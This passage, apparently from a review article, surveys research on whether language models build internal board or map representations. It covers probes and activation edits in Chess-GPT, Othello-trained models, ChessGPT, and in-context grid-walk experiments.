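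Some other facts about a position have the same problem. A linear probe for castling rights, which depend on whether the king and rooks have moved, scored 1.00 on the trained network but also 0.89 on the untrained one. Move number predicts castling rights well. The probe for a legal en passant capture scored 0.96 on the trained network and 0.00 on the untrained one, so Chess-GPT represents this part of the state, which the positions of the pieces alone don't determine. Relations among several pieces were harder to decode. Probes scored only 0.68 for forks, where one piece attacks two others, and 0.67 for pins, where a piece shields its own king.

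### Editing the board

To test whether Chess-GPT uses the board state encoded in its activations, Karvonen took 5,000 positions and, in each, identified the piece that the network's predicted move would move. He then subtracted the probe's direction for that piece on that square from the residual stream at several layers, leaving the text unchanged. If the network uses the encoded board state, its new moves should be legal on a board without that piece.

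For the larger network, 92.0% of the moves sampled after the edit were legal on the altered board, compared with 40.5% without the edit. But the edit has side effects. When Karvonen deleted a pawn from c2, the other pawns also became less distinct in the probe's output. He estimates that tuning the edit's strength for each position could raise the success rate to about 98%.

In *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026) repeated the deletion test on a 12-layer network they trained on Lichess games in UCI notation, with one token for each square. They used a separate set of probes for each phase of a move. They measured the total probability the network assigns to next tokens that can form part of a legal move, whereas Karvonen measured the share of sampled moves that were legal, so only the comparisons within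 each column below are exact.

| Edit | Chess-GPT, 16 layers: legal moves on the altered board | 12-layer network: probability on legal tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.5% | 41.0% |
| Along a linear probe's direction | 92.0% | 88.8% |
| Along directions from sparse autoencoders | not tested | about 41% |

The summary of the 2026 paper reports a success rate of 88% for linear probes and 41% for sparse autoencoders, but the network scores 41.0% with no edit at all. It usually puts about 60% of the probability on its top move, and deleting the piece makes that move illegal but leaves the rest legal. The autoencoder edits improved on the unedited score by an amount that was statistically detectable but too small to matter in practice.

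Davis and colleagues also added random vectors of the same length as the probe edits. The network's top prediction stayed the same 98.75% of the time with the random vectors, compared with 0.05% with the probe edits, so the effect of an edit depends heavily on its direction.

The failure of the autoencoders matters for general models because a linear probe needs a researcher to name the facts in advance, which is easy in chess but much harder in ordinary text. An unsupervised dictionary would avoid this. Davis and colleagues suspect that the training objective favors directions that make the activations easy to reconstruct, even if they don't match chess concepts. Still, in Chess-GPT, the best dictionary recovered the board with an F1 of 0.85, against 0.98 for linear probes. Reading a position from a dictionary may be easier than using it to edit the position cleanly.

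### Player skill

Karvonen also trained a probe to tell from Chess-GPT's activations between turns 25 and 35 whether White was rated below 1,550 or above 2,050. It was right 90.5% of the time, compared with 69.3% for a probe trained on an untrained network. An earlier attempt to predict the exact rating was less informative, because most players in the data have similar ratings and even the untrained network gave an average error of only 215 points, compared with 150 for Chess-GPT.

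He then computed the average activations for 2,000 games by strong players and 2,000 by weak ones, and added the difference to the network's activations during play. The larger network's score against Stockfish rose only from 69.6% to 72.3% in ordinary games, but from 16.7% to 43.2% in games that began with 20 random moves.

The network probably predicts weak moves because a game full of random moves looks like a game between weak players. The skill probe classified 99.4% of these random-move games as low-skill. In tests of general models, a bad move may likewise be an accurate prediction of what a bad player would do next rather than a sign that the model has lost track of the pieces.

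### Could a decoder read the board off the text?

Chess notation names the square where each moved piece lands, so the probe may recover only which piece last landed on each square.

A simple decoder could begin with the starting position and write each piece onto its destination, but never clear the square that the piece left. After "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6 3.d4 h6", it has 58 of the 64 squares right. Its six errors are leftover pieces on e2, g1, d2, e7, b8 and h7. A score that excludes pieces on their starting squares ignores all six errors, so the decoder gets a perfect F1 of 1. The exclusion deals with pieces that haven't moved, but it makes this second confound worse.

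Once a piece moves twice, the decoder makes errors that the exclusion doesn't hide. If the game continues "4.Bc4 g6 5.Bb5", it places white bishops on both b5 and c4. Castling also causes errors, because it is written in PGN as "O-O", without the new squares of the king and rook. So do en passant captures, because the captured pawn disappears from a square that isn't in the notation for the move.

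Karvonen responds to such worries by arguing that the board is not a linear function of the input, so a linear probe cannot compute it on its own. This answers one version of the objection well, because the probe receives only a single vector, taken at the period, where the network must already have gathered the information. But the network could have gathered the latest mention of each square without working out which squares had since become empty. This is unlikely to fully explain Chess-GPT, because a network that kept pieces on squares they had left would often try to move them from there, and Chess-GPT's moves are almost always legal. That argument would not apply to a general model that plays less reliably.

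Untrained networks are too weak a baseline here, because random attention heads blur the earlier moves together. Davis and colleagues also used a baseline that probes the token and position embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer. It got 78% of squares right, compared with 95% at the best layers. But those embeddings contain only the current token and its position, so this baseline doesn't test a lookup over the whole game either.

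A baseline classifier trained on the text alone would address the objection. For each square, it would receive the last piece to land there, how long ago it landed, and whether a piece of the same type and colour has since landed elsewhere. It would learn which pieces have probably moved away without replaying the game, much like the classifier that predicted Othello boards without simulating flips. Neither Karvonen nor Davis and colleagues report such a comparison.

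Davis and colleagues also tested whether the route to a position affects the activations. They grouped 200,000 move sequences by their final board and found that sequences ending in the same position produced more similar activations than random pairs did, especially in later layers. This is consistent with a network that represents positions and not just histories. However, boards that occur at least ten times in such a sample probably come mostly from openings, where players make the same moves in a different order. A lookup of last mentions would usually give the same result for every sequence that reaches the same board.

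One of their edits is harder to explain by lookup. After "e2e4 d7d5", the network gave 75.8% of its probability to capturing the pawn on d5. The researchers then edited the activations to place Black's pawns as if Black had played e7e5 instead, which leaves the white pawn on e4 with no legal move. The network now gave 76% to moving the d2 pawn and almost nothing to moving the e4 pawn. The edit altered White's legal pawn moves by changing only black pawns. This is a single example, though, and a larger set of such edits would be more convincing than edits that delete the piece about to move.

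Mei's *Understanding How Chess-Playing Language Models Compute Linear Board Representations* proposes an algorithm by which a network trained on PGN computes the board. If it holds up, it could settle whether the network applies moves or looks up squares.

### The missing test on general models

No published study appears to have trained linear board probes on an unmodified general model, such as Llama, Qwen, Gemma or Pythia, as it reads PGN. Karvonen considered starting from a Llama model but decided against it because of the cost. He did fine-tune GPT-2 on an equal mix of web text and chess games, and found that it learned to play and could still write plausible prose. He left the study of its internal board for later work. Harang and colleagues judged GPT-4o by its output, partly because probes depend on one particular model's activations.

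The test can be run on models with public weights. If a probe failed on Qwen2.5-7B or Llama3.1-8B, which did so poorly in the tests by Hwang and colleagues, the model might never have learned the game. Researchers should first have several sizes of a model continue PGN records from the middle of unfamiliar games, then probe the ones that usually produce legal moves. Versions without chat training are better for this because they simply continue the record.

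Choosing which token to read takes more care than in Chess-GPT. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026), which trains a language model to interpret a chess engine's internal states, reports that the tokenizer splits square names inconsistently. It adds a dedicated token for every square and piece, but doing that here would alter the model under test. It is simpler to end the text at the period before White's move and read the last token, regardless of how the earlier text was split.

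Llama3.1-8B also needs a larger probe. Its residual stream has 4,096 numbers, so each square's probe has 53,248 weights instead of 6,656. The extra weights give the probe more room to memorise, and the larger vector can carry more of the raw text. Experimenters should therefore run the same probe on an untrained copy of the model and the text-only classifier on the same games.

The test games should include human games played after the model's training ended and games of random legal moves, where guessing from typical positions doesn't help. The most useful squares to score are those whose current contents the notation doesn't state directly: squares that a piece has visited and left, the king's and rook's squares after castling, and the square of a pawn captured en passant. Pairs of sequences such as "4.Bc4 g6 5.Bb5" and "4.Bb5 g6 5.Bc4" are also useful because they contain the same moves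 but end with the bishop on different squares.

PGN offers a way to distinguish incremental tracking from query-time retrieval. At the period after a move number, the text has not yet indicated which piece will move, but if the next character is "B", it will be a bishop. Researchers could probe for the bishops' squares at both points and compare the results.

| Result | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
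| The probe beats the text-only classifier at the period, including on squares the text doesn't settle, and edits change which moves are legal | The model tracks the board as Chess-GPT does |
| The bishops' squares are decodable after "B" but not at the period | The model retrieves a piece's position when it needs it |
| The probe succeeds, but edits do no more than random vectors of the same length | The board is present, but the model may not use it |
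| The probe does no better than the text-only classifier | There is no evidence of a board beyond what the notation names |
| The probe fails, although the model plays legally in random games | The labels, the token or the linear form may be wrong |

The first linear probes failed on Othello-GPT because their labels were unsuitable, so a negative result on a general model would be convincing only after researchers had tried both kinds of label, several tokens around the move and a non-linear probe.

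## Pretrained language models retrained on Othello and chess

Researchers can take a model pretrained on language and continue training it on game records before probing it. To measure what the language training contributes, they also need to train a second model with the same architecture on the same games, starting from random weights. If the pretrained model learns faster or plays better, its training on ordinary text was useful for the game.

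### Seven language models trained on Othello

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models to predict Othello moves: GPT-2, T5, BART, Flan-T5, Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. T5, BART and Flan-T5 process the whole input with one part of the network and generate the output with another. The other four predict each token from the ones before it, as Othello-GPT does. Yuan and Søgaard used pretrained and non-pretrained versions and varied the number of training games. They measured error rates on predicting the next move (the one-hop task) and on looking one move further ahead (the two-hop task).

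The two-hop task depends more on the flips. After Black opens with C5, White can answer C4, C6 or E6. If White plays C4, Black's legal moves are B3, C3, D3, E3 and F3. If White plays E6, they are F3, F4, F5, F6 and F7. Only F3 is on both lists, so a model working two moves ahead has to account for how the first move changes the board.

Yuan and Søgaard conclude that the models learn to play Othello and also induce the layout of the board. The "Othello world model hypothesis" is the claim that a network trained on move lists forms a model of the board, and they consider their findings much stronger evidence for it than the earlier work on Othello-GPT. The new evidence is a comparison of the models' internal representations with one another. Low error rates alone would not have been much stronger evidence, since Othello-GPT already made almost no illegal moves.

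### Aligning the moves of two models

A trained model represents each move, such as C5, with a vector called an embedding. The numbers in the vector can't be compared directly with those in another model, because two networks that learn the same thing will usually arrange it along different directions. The distances between the vectors may still be similar. If both models place C5 close to C4 and far from H8, one set of vectors could be a rotated copy of the other.

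Researchers first developed methods for finding such rotations to translate words between languages without a dictionary. Applied to Othello, the usual procedure is:

1. Train models A and B separately and take from each a vector for every move, a₁, a₂ and so on from A, and b₁, b₂ and so on from B.
2. Guess which vectors correspond, using only the overall shape of the two sets.
3. Find the rotation W that makes the sum of the squared distances |Waᵢ − bᵢ|² as small as possible for the guessed pairs. This has an exact solution.
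4. Apply W to all of A's vectors, pair each with its nearest neighbour in B, and repeat step 3 until the pairs stop changing.
5. Check the result against the true names of the moves. The alignment is right about C5 if A's vector for C5 lands nearest to B's.

In the supervised version, the researcher gives the algorithm some correct pairs at the start, while the unsupervised version uses the names only at the last step. With 60 moves, random pairing would be right about 1.7% of the time.

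Yuan and Søgaard, who presented the work at an ICLR 2025 workshop, report up to 99% accuracy in what they call unsupervised grounding, though the highest value in their table of alignment results is 97.2%. The models in that comparison were trained on 20,000 games without pretraining, so they count here as game-trained networks even though they have the design of general language models. The alignment therefore supports the view that the Othello results don't depend on one design, but it can't show that language training helps a model represent a board.

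Unsupervised alignment does have an advantage over a supervised probe, because it needs no board labels. To train a probe, researchers need the true board for every example. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026), a study of chess networks, labelled the positions in 50,000 games to train its probes. Researchers also have to choose suitable labels, and the first linear probes on Othello-GPT did poorly because their labels were unsuitable. Unsupervised alignment also removes the risk that a probe computes the board itself, because no probe is trained to output one.

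But the two methods also measure different things. A probe's output changes from move to move, so a good probe shows D4 as black after C5 and white after C4. The embedding of a move such as D4 or C4 is the same vector in every game, so even perfect agreement between two models on all 60 vectors doesn't show whether either model represents the current colour of a disc.

The shared structure could also come from simple statistics. Nearby squares often become playable at about the same time, so a model that learns only which moves tend to follow others would place neighbouring squares close together. Two such models would align well without tracking the state of any game. A useful control would be to build move vectors from counts of consecutive moves and align them with the vectors of a trained network. If they align as well as the vectors of two trained networks do, the alignment between networks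 is weak evidence for world models.

Othello's symmetry is a further problem, because the starting position looks the same after a half-turn or a reflection in either long diagonal. In games of random legal moves, the correct pairing of squares should therefore fit about as well as three rotated or reflected pairings. An algorithm that consistently picks the correct one must be using something else, perhaps chance features of the games both models saw. Human games can distinguish the pairings if players favour one of the four equivalent first moves, but that preference comes from players' habits rather than the rules.

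Alignment also involves no intervention, so an alignment score can't show whether a model would play differently if its representation changed. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Zhang, Hazineh and Chiu did find that the linear representation of opposing discs in Othello-GPT causally affects its choice of move, in line with the edits by Li's and Nanda's groups. By the criteria used for Othello-GPT, this older evidence is stronger because it shows that the board can be decoded after each move and that the network uses it, though the new evidence covers more model designs.

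### ChessGPT

An earlier chess study, *ChessGPT* (Feng, Luo and colleagues, 2023), did start with a general language model. It continued the training of RedPajama-3B, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, on both games and writing about chess. The game data included 17.5 million games from Lichess, 3 million games between chess engines and 3.2 million puzzles. The writing came from about 8,000 books as well as blogs, forums, video transcripts and 245,000 games with written comments. This produced ChessGPT-Base, and further training on instructions and conversations produced ChessGPT-Chat.

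Feng and colleagues tested state tracking by having models complete a UCI move with a legal destination, a task from BIG-bench, and convert a game in UCI or PGN to the FEN of the final position. The table gives the scores for short games and then for long ones.

| Task | LLaMA-7B | RedPajama-3B | ChessGPT-Base | ChessGPT-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal destination, real games | 29.5%, 53.0% | 23.2%, 51.9% | 99.5%, 98.1% | 98.5%, 97.6% |
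| Legal destination, synthetic games | 31.3%, 45.8% | 24.9%, 42.2% | 94.2%, 92.8% | 92.3%, 85.1% |
| UCI to FEN, similarity | 2.2%, 1.8% | 5.2%, 3.8% | 95.1%, 85.7% | 95.7%, 81.4% |
| PGN to FEN, similarity | 6.0%, 5.7% | 2.8%, 8.9% | 96.7%, 95.4% | 95.8%, 82.7% |

The FEN scores measure how similar the model's text is to the correct line, based on edit distance, not the share of boards that are correct. A 65-character line at 95% similarity has about three wrong characters, so many of ChessGPT's boards probably contain an error.

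The baselines below 10% are too low to be explained by a failure to track the game alone. A model that ignored the moves and always wrote the starting position would score roughly 70% after "1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6 3. d4 h6", because 21 edits turn that answer into the correct FEN. A model that scores 5% is probably not writing anything that resembles a FEN. On the legal-destination task, where the answer is just a square, the same two models scored between 23% and 53%. The conversion test therefore shows that ChessGPT learned to do the task, but it is a poor measure of how well its base model could already track the board.

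ChessGPT's training data also included 1.9 million synthetic examples of tasks such as converting PGN to FEN, converting UCI to FEN and listing legal moves. The researchers made these examples from a different month of Lichess games, so the model had not already seen the answers. But they had explicitly trained it to produce the board, whereas Othello-GPT and Chess-GPT were never given one. ChessGPT's success therefore doesn't show that a model learns to represent the board just from predicting moves.

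ChessGPT-Base's performance also depended on how the question was asked. Despite scoring 95% on the formal test, it failed to give a coherent answer when Feng and colleagues asked it in ordinary conversation to convert a PGN to FEN. ChessGPT-Chat did better in conversation but worse on long games, most clearly in PGN. The researchers suggest there may be a trade-off between language ability and state tracking.

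### Does the language training help?

A far smaller network trained on no prose can beat ChessGPT at chess puzzles. In *Generalization or Memorization?*, Tang (2026) trained KinGPT, a network with 25 million parameters, from scratch on 13.4 million pairs of a position and its best move. On 600 positions from checkmate puzzles, KinGPT gave a legal move 99.5% of the time and a correct one 84.6% of the time. The corresponding figures were 83.7% and 27.9% for ChessGPT-Base, and 19.3% and 1.2% for unmodified RedPajama.

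Tang argues that pattern-matching explains most of what chess-trained language models achieve on such tests. The comparison shows that puzzle scores are weak evidence of a general understanding of chess. It doesn't show that language training makes a model worse at chess, because nearly all of KinGPT's training examples were puzzles, while ChessGPT's covered many other things. Another version of KinGPT, trained on about 55,000 positions from engine games, made legal moves only 28.3% of the time, so the amount and kind of chess data matter a great deal even when the design stays the same.

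The prompt also affects accuracy. ChessGPT-Base originally solved 26.5% of a set of mate-in-one problems, and 71.4% when the prompt added that the player could mate in one move. Tang tried a similar hint on puzzles that also included longer mates, and accuracy rose only from 27.9% to 30.5%.

*Learning the Latent Rules of a Game from Data* (Fauber, 2024) is a more direct attempt to teach the rules to small pretrained models. Each prompt listed pieces and their squares, such as "h1:K, a2:P", and asked for White's next move. Ten pretrained models, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, gave no legal moves on 1,000 boards. After training on a million examples, OPT-125M, a general model with 125 million parameters, nearly always gave a legal move.

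That result is less impressive than it sounds, because the pool of 10 million examples contained only about 80,000 different combinations of board and move. A random sample of a million therefore has an average of 12 copies of each. Many test boards must also have been in the training data, and Fauber acknowledges that common positions appear in both. On separate problems where the goal was a check or checkmate in one move, a version of OPT-125M trained without that goal stated in the prompt made legal moves 60% of the time. The experiment also didn't include a copy of OPT-125M trained from random weights, so it can't separate the effect of the earlier language training from that of the million examples.

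*Word Play for Playing Othello (Reverses)* (2022) started from GPT-2 partly because transfer from a pretrained model can speed up learning. But a pretrained language model also comes with a vocabulary built for words. Junkin and Nathanson (2025), in *Causal Masking on Spatial Data*, found that two general models, Llama and Pythia, failed to learn chess positions with their standard tokenizers, which merge some neighbouring pieces into one token, such as "pk" for a black pawn beside a black king. Training worked once they split the text into single characters and wrote each empty square as a period.

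Junkin and Nathanson's larger model, Llama, with 1.3 billion parameters, played far better than Pythia, with 140 million. Both are larger than 50-million-parameter networks that play well, so they suspect that either better pretraining or size made the difference. Another possible explanation is that Llama saw four times as much chess, since both models trained for 200,000 steps but the listed batch size was 32,768 tokens for Llama and 8,192 for Pythia.

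Retraining a language model on chess can make it worse at other tasks. *UniMaia* (2026), which uses written instructions to steer a chess program, tried a version of ChessGPT with additional training on move prediction. The combined system became worse at following instructions, which the researchers attribute to the specialisation.

### Positions or move lists

To choose a good move from a move list, a model has to work out the board position and then evaluate it, whereas a model given the FEN only has to evaluate the position. Junkin and Nathanson write the move-list task as G∘(F→S), where G turns a PGN into a position and F→S turns a position into a move. They expected the extra step to make learning harder, though they call this an intuition rather than a proof.

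Llama and Pythia were given only positions. The model that learned from move lists was a separate 50-million-parameter network with Chess-GPT's design, trained from scratch on about a billion games in which Stockfish played White at full strength. Another network of the same size learned from positions.

| Model | Input | Chose Stockfish's best move | Estimated Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, pretrained | FEN and a list of legal moves | 58% | 2,630 |
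| Small network, from scratch | FEN | over 60% | 2,680 |
| Small network, from scratch | PGN | 40% | 2,000, as White only |

The models trained on positions were clearly stronger, but not clearly better at making legal moves, since all three did so almost 100% of the time. Llama's 99.91% is the least informative of these figures, because its prompt listed the legal moves and it could copy one. The network that read PGN had to infer which moves were legal, so its near-perfect record is better evidence of a usable internal board.

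The results suggest that having to work out the board makes a model play worse without making more illegal moves. But the experiment doesn't isolate this effect, because the models also differ in other ways. Llama is 26 times the size of the PGN network and had language training. The two small networks are a closer match, but the FEN network, which read positions, learned from labels for the best move, while the PGN network learned to continue games that included weaker opponents' moves. The PGN network also used causal masking, so each token could draw only on earlier tokens, while the FEN network could use the whole board at every point. The researchers trained each model only once.

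The Elo figures also need careful reading. The PGN network lost all its games as Black, so its rating falls to 1,301 when both colours are counted. The researchers blame the losses on training games where the strong player always had White, which is a gap in the data unrelated to reconstructing the board.

The small difference that Hwang and colleagues found between FEN and PGN prompts doesn't rule out a drop in performance either, because those prompts also listed the legal moves. A cleaner test would give the same pretrained model the same positions in both PGN and FEN, with the same target moves and no list of legal moves.

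The small FEN network matched Llama with a small fraction of the parameters and no training on prose, so general pretraining is unnecessary for strong play from a given position. This comparison doesn't show whether pretraining makes it easier to infer the board from moves, because Llama never had to do that.

Some researchers now give the language model a representation of the position so that it doesn't have to infer the position itself. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* connects a general model, SmolLM3, to a chess engine's network through added layers, so that SmolLM3 can use the engine's representation while it writes. SmolLM3 has to learn to read that representation, starting with simple facts about the current board and then positions that would follow from a series of moves.

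### The model before retraining

If researchers find a representation of the board in a retrained model, it may have formed during retraining. Training on millions of games changes the weights that might have held an earlier, weaker representation, so researchers can't tell from ChessGPT's high scores after retraining whether its base model represented the board partially or not at all.

The low scores before retraining don't settle this either. Llama chose the best move about 0.6% of the time before its chess training, although the prompt listed the legal moves. Picking at random from a list of 30 moves would find the best one about 3% of the time. Llama was evidently not doing the task as intended, so its score is almost no evidence of how much chess it knew. The ten models that never gave Fauber a legal move may have failed for the same reason.

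Faster learning would be better evidence that the model carried over something useful from pretraining, but that need not be a representation of the board. Language training teaches a network to copy earlier words and to find the last mention of a name, and both skills help with chess notation. To distinguish these skills from a board representation, researchers would have to probe both the original pretrained model and copies saved during retraining. If a probe of the original model already beats the text-only classifier, the model represented some of the board before retraining.

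## Invented grids and graphs given as sequences in the prompt

Researchers can test a general model without retraining it by inventing a world that appears in no training text and presenting it entirely in the prompt. They usually use a map whose places have ordinary words as names. The model reads the names in the order a walk visits them and has to infer from that order which places are next to each other.

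### A walk on a small grid

Here is a map with nine places:

| apple | bird | car |
|---|---|---|
| egg | house | milk |
| plane | opera | box |

Each step moves to a random horizontal or vertical neighbour on the grid. One walk reads "apple bird house egg plane opera box milk car bird", and the next word has to be apple, car or house. The prompt contains the walk but not the grid.

A model could predict the next word by working out the grid and finding "bird" on it, or by copying "house", the word that followed "bird" the first time. Copying always gives a legal step, because consecutive words in a walk are neighbours. Other questions are harder to answer by copying. For example, this walk never steps between apple and egg, and it doesn't directly show which word is two places to the right of egg.

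The map stays the same throughout, unlike the arrangement of pieces in a chess game. Only the current position changes, and it is given by the last word in the sequence. These experiments therefore test whether a model infers a fixed layout, not whether it updates a world state after each event.

### How the activations change as the walk gets longer

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025, *ICLR*) ran this test mainly on Llama-3.1-8B and repeated it on four other Llama and Gemma models. They used a 4×4 grid, a ring of 10 words and a hexagonal lattice of 30 words. For the ring, the prompt listed random pairs of neighbours instead of a walk.

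They averaged each word's activations over its occurrences in the last 50 tokens, then plotted the averages in two dimensions using principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the averages differ most. As the prompt grew, the plot came to resemble the hidden layout. Apple and orange, which were on opposite sides of one ring, appeared close together at layer 6, as their meanings would suggest, but on opposite sides at layer 26.

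When the researchers put the days of the week on a ring in scrambled order, the first two components kept the calendar order and the next two showed the new one. With enough context, the model's predictions followed the new order.

To measure the fit, they calculated the Dirichlet energy, E = Σ Aᵢⱼ|hᵢ − hⱼ|², where hᵢ is the average activation for word i and Aᵢⱼ is 1 for neighbours and 0 for other pairs. The energy is low when neighbours have similar activations. It reached its minimum shortly before accuracy (the total probability on valid next words) began to rise quickly. Arditi (2026) reproduced the grid experiment in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* and found about 90% accuracy after roughly 1,000 words.

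Park and colleagues considered whether copying could explain Llama's accuracy. Their baseline counts a prediction as correct if the current word has appeared earlier in the prompt, which has probability 1 − ((n − 1)/n)^l for n words and a prompt of length l. For a 25-word grid, this probability is 87% after 50 words. Unlike the baseline, Llama's accuracy rose slowly at first and then steeply. But the baseline assumes perfect copying, so the mismatch doesn't rule out that Llama was copying unreliably.

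Park and colleagues' intervention is better evidence. They changed the last word's activation so that its first two components matched those of another word on the map. On the grid, the model's top prediction was a neighbour of that other word 57% of the time, compared with 17% without the change and 16% with a random vector. They call the test preliminary and the causal relationship incomplete.

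### Can averaging produce the grid?

Arditi argues that the geometry is a byproduct of copying. Some attention heads, called previous-token heads, add information about the preceding word to the current word's activation. Others, called induction heads, attend to the words that followed earlier occurrences of the current word. Together they form an induction circuit, which can predict "house" after "bird" without a map.

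The previous-token heads could also create the grid in the plots. The representation of each "bird" contains some information about the neighbour before it, so averaging over many occurrences mixes the word with all its neighbours.

The effect is easy to calculate for the small grid. Suppose the nine words start as vectors of length 1 at right angles to each other, so the dot product of any two is 0. Add to each word the average of its neighbours:

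- Apple becomes apple + ½(bird + egg).
- Bird becomes bird + ⅓(apple + car + house).
- Car becomes car + ½(bird + milk).
- Box becomes box + ½(milk + opera).

The dot product of apple with bird is now 1/3 + 1/2 = 5/6. With car, two places away, it is 1/4, and with box, in the opposite corner, it is still 0. Similarity falls with distance on the grid, although the calculation never computed any positions. Arditi did the same with 16 random vectors of 4,096 numbers, and their principal components showed a clear 4×4 grid.

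Arditi then switched off attention heads in Llama. Without the 32 strongest induction heads, accuracy fell from about 90% to 40%, but the grid remained visible. Without the 32 strongest previous-token heads, accuracy fell to about 30% and the grid broke up. Switching off 32 other heads left accuracy at about 85%. Copying therefore accounts for much of the performance.

Arditi acknowledges that the averaging account doesn't explain why the grid becomes clear only after many words, since previous-token heads work from the start of the prompt. Park and colleagues never averaged over more than the last 50 tokens, so longer prompts didn't simply give them more occurrences to average.

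Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, argue that Llama-3.1-8B both copies and infers structure. They mixed stretches of walks on a grid with stretches of walks on a ring, using the same 16 words for both. With equal amounts of each, they could recover both layouts from separate sets of directions in the model's activations, whereas they would expect copying to produce a single blend. Running Arditi's averaging on the same mixture would test that expectation. Their energy measure gives less support, because it should fall as the layout becomes clearer, but it rose slightly with longer prompts, from 0.785 to 0.828.

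They also replaced the last word's activation in a ring prompt with one from a grid prompt. Doing this in late layers made the model more likely to predict grid neighbours, even for pairs of words that never appeared together in the ring prompt. But those pairs could have appeared together in the grid prompt, and an activation near the end of the network already contains much of the next prediction, so the replacement may have carried over an answer copied from the grid prompt. A stronger test would use pairs missing from both prompts.

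Ransome (2026) reports in the blog post *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?* that removing the directions that hold the layout also affects the prediction of neighbours. This suggests the model uses the information, but a record of each word's neighbours would be enough to explain the result.

### Asking about words further apart

Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, tested whether models could use the layout for something other than continuing the walk. They call a representation "deployable" in a context if it helps cause the model's response there, and "inert" if it doesn't. They tested OLMo-2-13B and three sizes of Gemma 3 on 4×4 and 5×5 grids and on lines of 16 and 25 words.

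In their first experiment, the task was still to predict the next word. The models reliably continued the walk with a valid neighbour when it was the beginning of their own answer, but struggled when it was in the user's message, although the layout was about equally clear in their activations in both cases. Walks of 1,500 words didn't help.

One would expect this from an induction circuit. In the first version, the model predicts directly from the walk's last word. In the second, a few formatting tokens separate that word from the prediction, so the model can't just look up what followed the current token earlier in the prompt.

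The second experiment gave the models a walk followed by example pairs that illustrated a rule. On the small grid, the prompt might end with "apple → car, plane → box, egg →", where the answer is milk, two places to the right of egg. The models got only about 40% right on the 4×4 grid, whether the rule was to move one place or two.

Simple guessing does almost as well. For one-place rules, choosing a random neighbour seen in the walk is right 33.3% of the time. For two-place rules, the prompt shows six of the eight possible pairs. Those pairs contain 12 words and the question contains a 13th, so picking one of the three remaining words is also right a third of the time.

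When the prompt stated each word's coordinates, some models scored above 75%, so the rule was not their main obstacle. The layout was also less clear in the activations for the example pairs than in those for the walk. Lepori and colleagues infer from the wrong answers and this weaker geometry that the representations are inert, but they did not test this with an intervention. A model might use the layout and still make a mistake later.

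The reasoning models GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did better on lines, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. Gemini 2.5 Pro was nearly perfect when the prompt gave the layout, so it had trouble either inferring the grid or using what it had inferred.

### Adding solved problems from other maps

*Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues, September 2026) reported that models could do much better on the two-place task after seeing solved problems. Each demonstration contained a walk, some example pairs and the correct answer. Fruit names marked the places, and every demonstration arranged them differently, so the model couldn't copy an answer from an earlier map.

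The researchers used five layouts, walks of 48 to 80 words, and up to 32 demonstrations before the same final question. With more demonstrations, accuracy rose on every layout for all three Qwen3 models they studied in detail (4, 8 and 14 billion parameters). It also rose when the demonstrations used different layouts from the question. Among newer commercial models, which had to answer without an explanation, GPT-6.1-Terra exceeded 80% accuracy with 32 demonstrations.

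Models can also learn from the demonstrations to rule out words, though this alone gives only 33% on the 4×4 grid. To measure this effect, Matsutani and colleagues shuffled the walk in the final question, which removes the information about neighbours but keeps the same words. The Qwen3 models did nearly as well on shuffled walks, so most of their improvement probably came from ruling out words. The commercial models did clearly worse, which is much better evidence that they used the layout.

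The researchers could examine activations only in the open models. They trained linear probes to place each fruit in two- or four-dimensional space so that neighbours were close together. The probes distinguished neighbours from other pairs about equally well with and without demonstrations. But the directions that encoded the layout changed, and probes trained on prompts with demonstrations failed to recover the layout from prompts without them.

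These probes also used activations averaged over each word's occurrences, so Arditi's objection applies to them. The control replaced the activations with random numbers, which contain no trace of a word's neighbours, and a better control would contain such traces. The score is calculated over pairs of words, so, like accuracy per square, it doesn't show how often the whole layout is right.

To test for a causal role, the researchers removed the directions that encoded the layout from the walk's activations. They did this in 20 rounds, training new probes each time and removing the directions those found. For comparison, they made changes of the same size in random directions. Removing the layout directions reduced the probability of the correct answer more than the random changes did, and this difference was larger with demonstrations than without.

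The result suggests that demonstrations make the models rely more on information about neighbours. It doesn't show that they use a map, because a model could also find a word two places away by looking up neighbours twice. Since the Qwen3 models did nearly as well on shuffled walks, the layout probably contributed little to their improvement.

Matsutani and colleagues also gave general models Othello games as plain move lists and asked for a legal next move. Demonstrations from other games helped here too. But a random empty square would be legal 41% of the time, so a model could improve a lot just by learning not to repeat a square. The prompt never named the game, so the demonstrations may also have shown the models what kind of answer to give.

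### Do the studies conflict?

The measurements are largely compatible, because a representation can affect one kind of prediction and not another. Lepori and colleagues reproduced the geometry that Park and colleagues had found, but tested it on different predictions. Park's group tested whether it affected the next word in a continuing walk, while Lepori's group asked for the next word after an interruption or for a word reached by a new rule. Matsutani and colleagues then changed the prompt and found that models made more use of the layout on the two-place task.

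The researchers disagree about how general the failure is. Lepori and colleagues gave models up to three worked problems on the same map and still saw poor results. Matsutani and colleagues used up to 32 problems on different maps, scored only the candidate words instead of accepting any output, and saw results improve. This shows that some models can do the task with the right prompt, so poor results without demonstrations don't establish a fixed limit.

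The most convincing evidence that models use the layout comes from models whose activations outsiders can't inspect, while the causal test used models that mostly succeeded by elimination. A better experiment would start with an open model that does much worse on shuffled walks, then remove the layout from its activations. Its test questions would leave several plausible words after elimination and include steps that the walk never took.

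## BART and T5 on beaker instructions and TextWorld adventures

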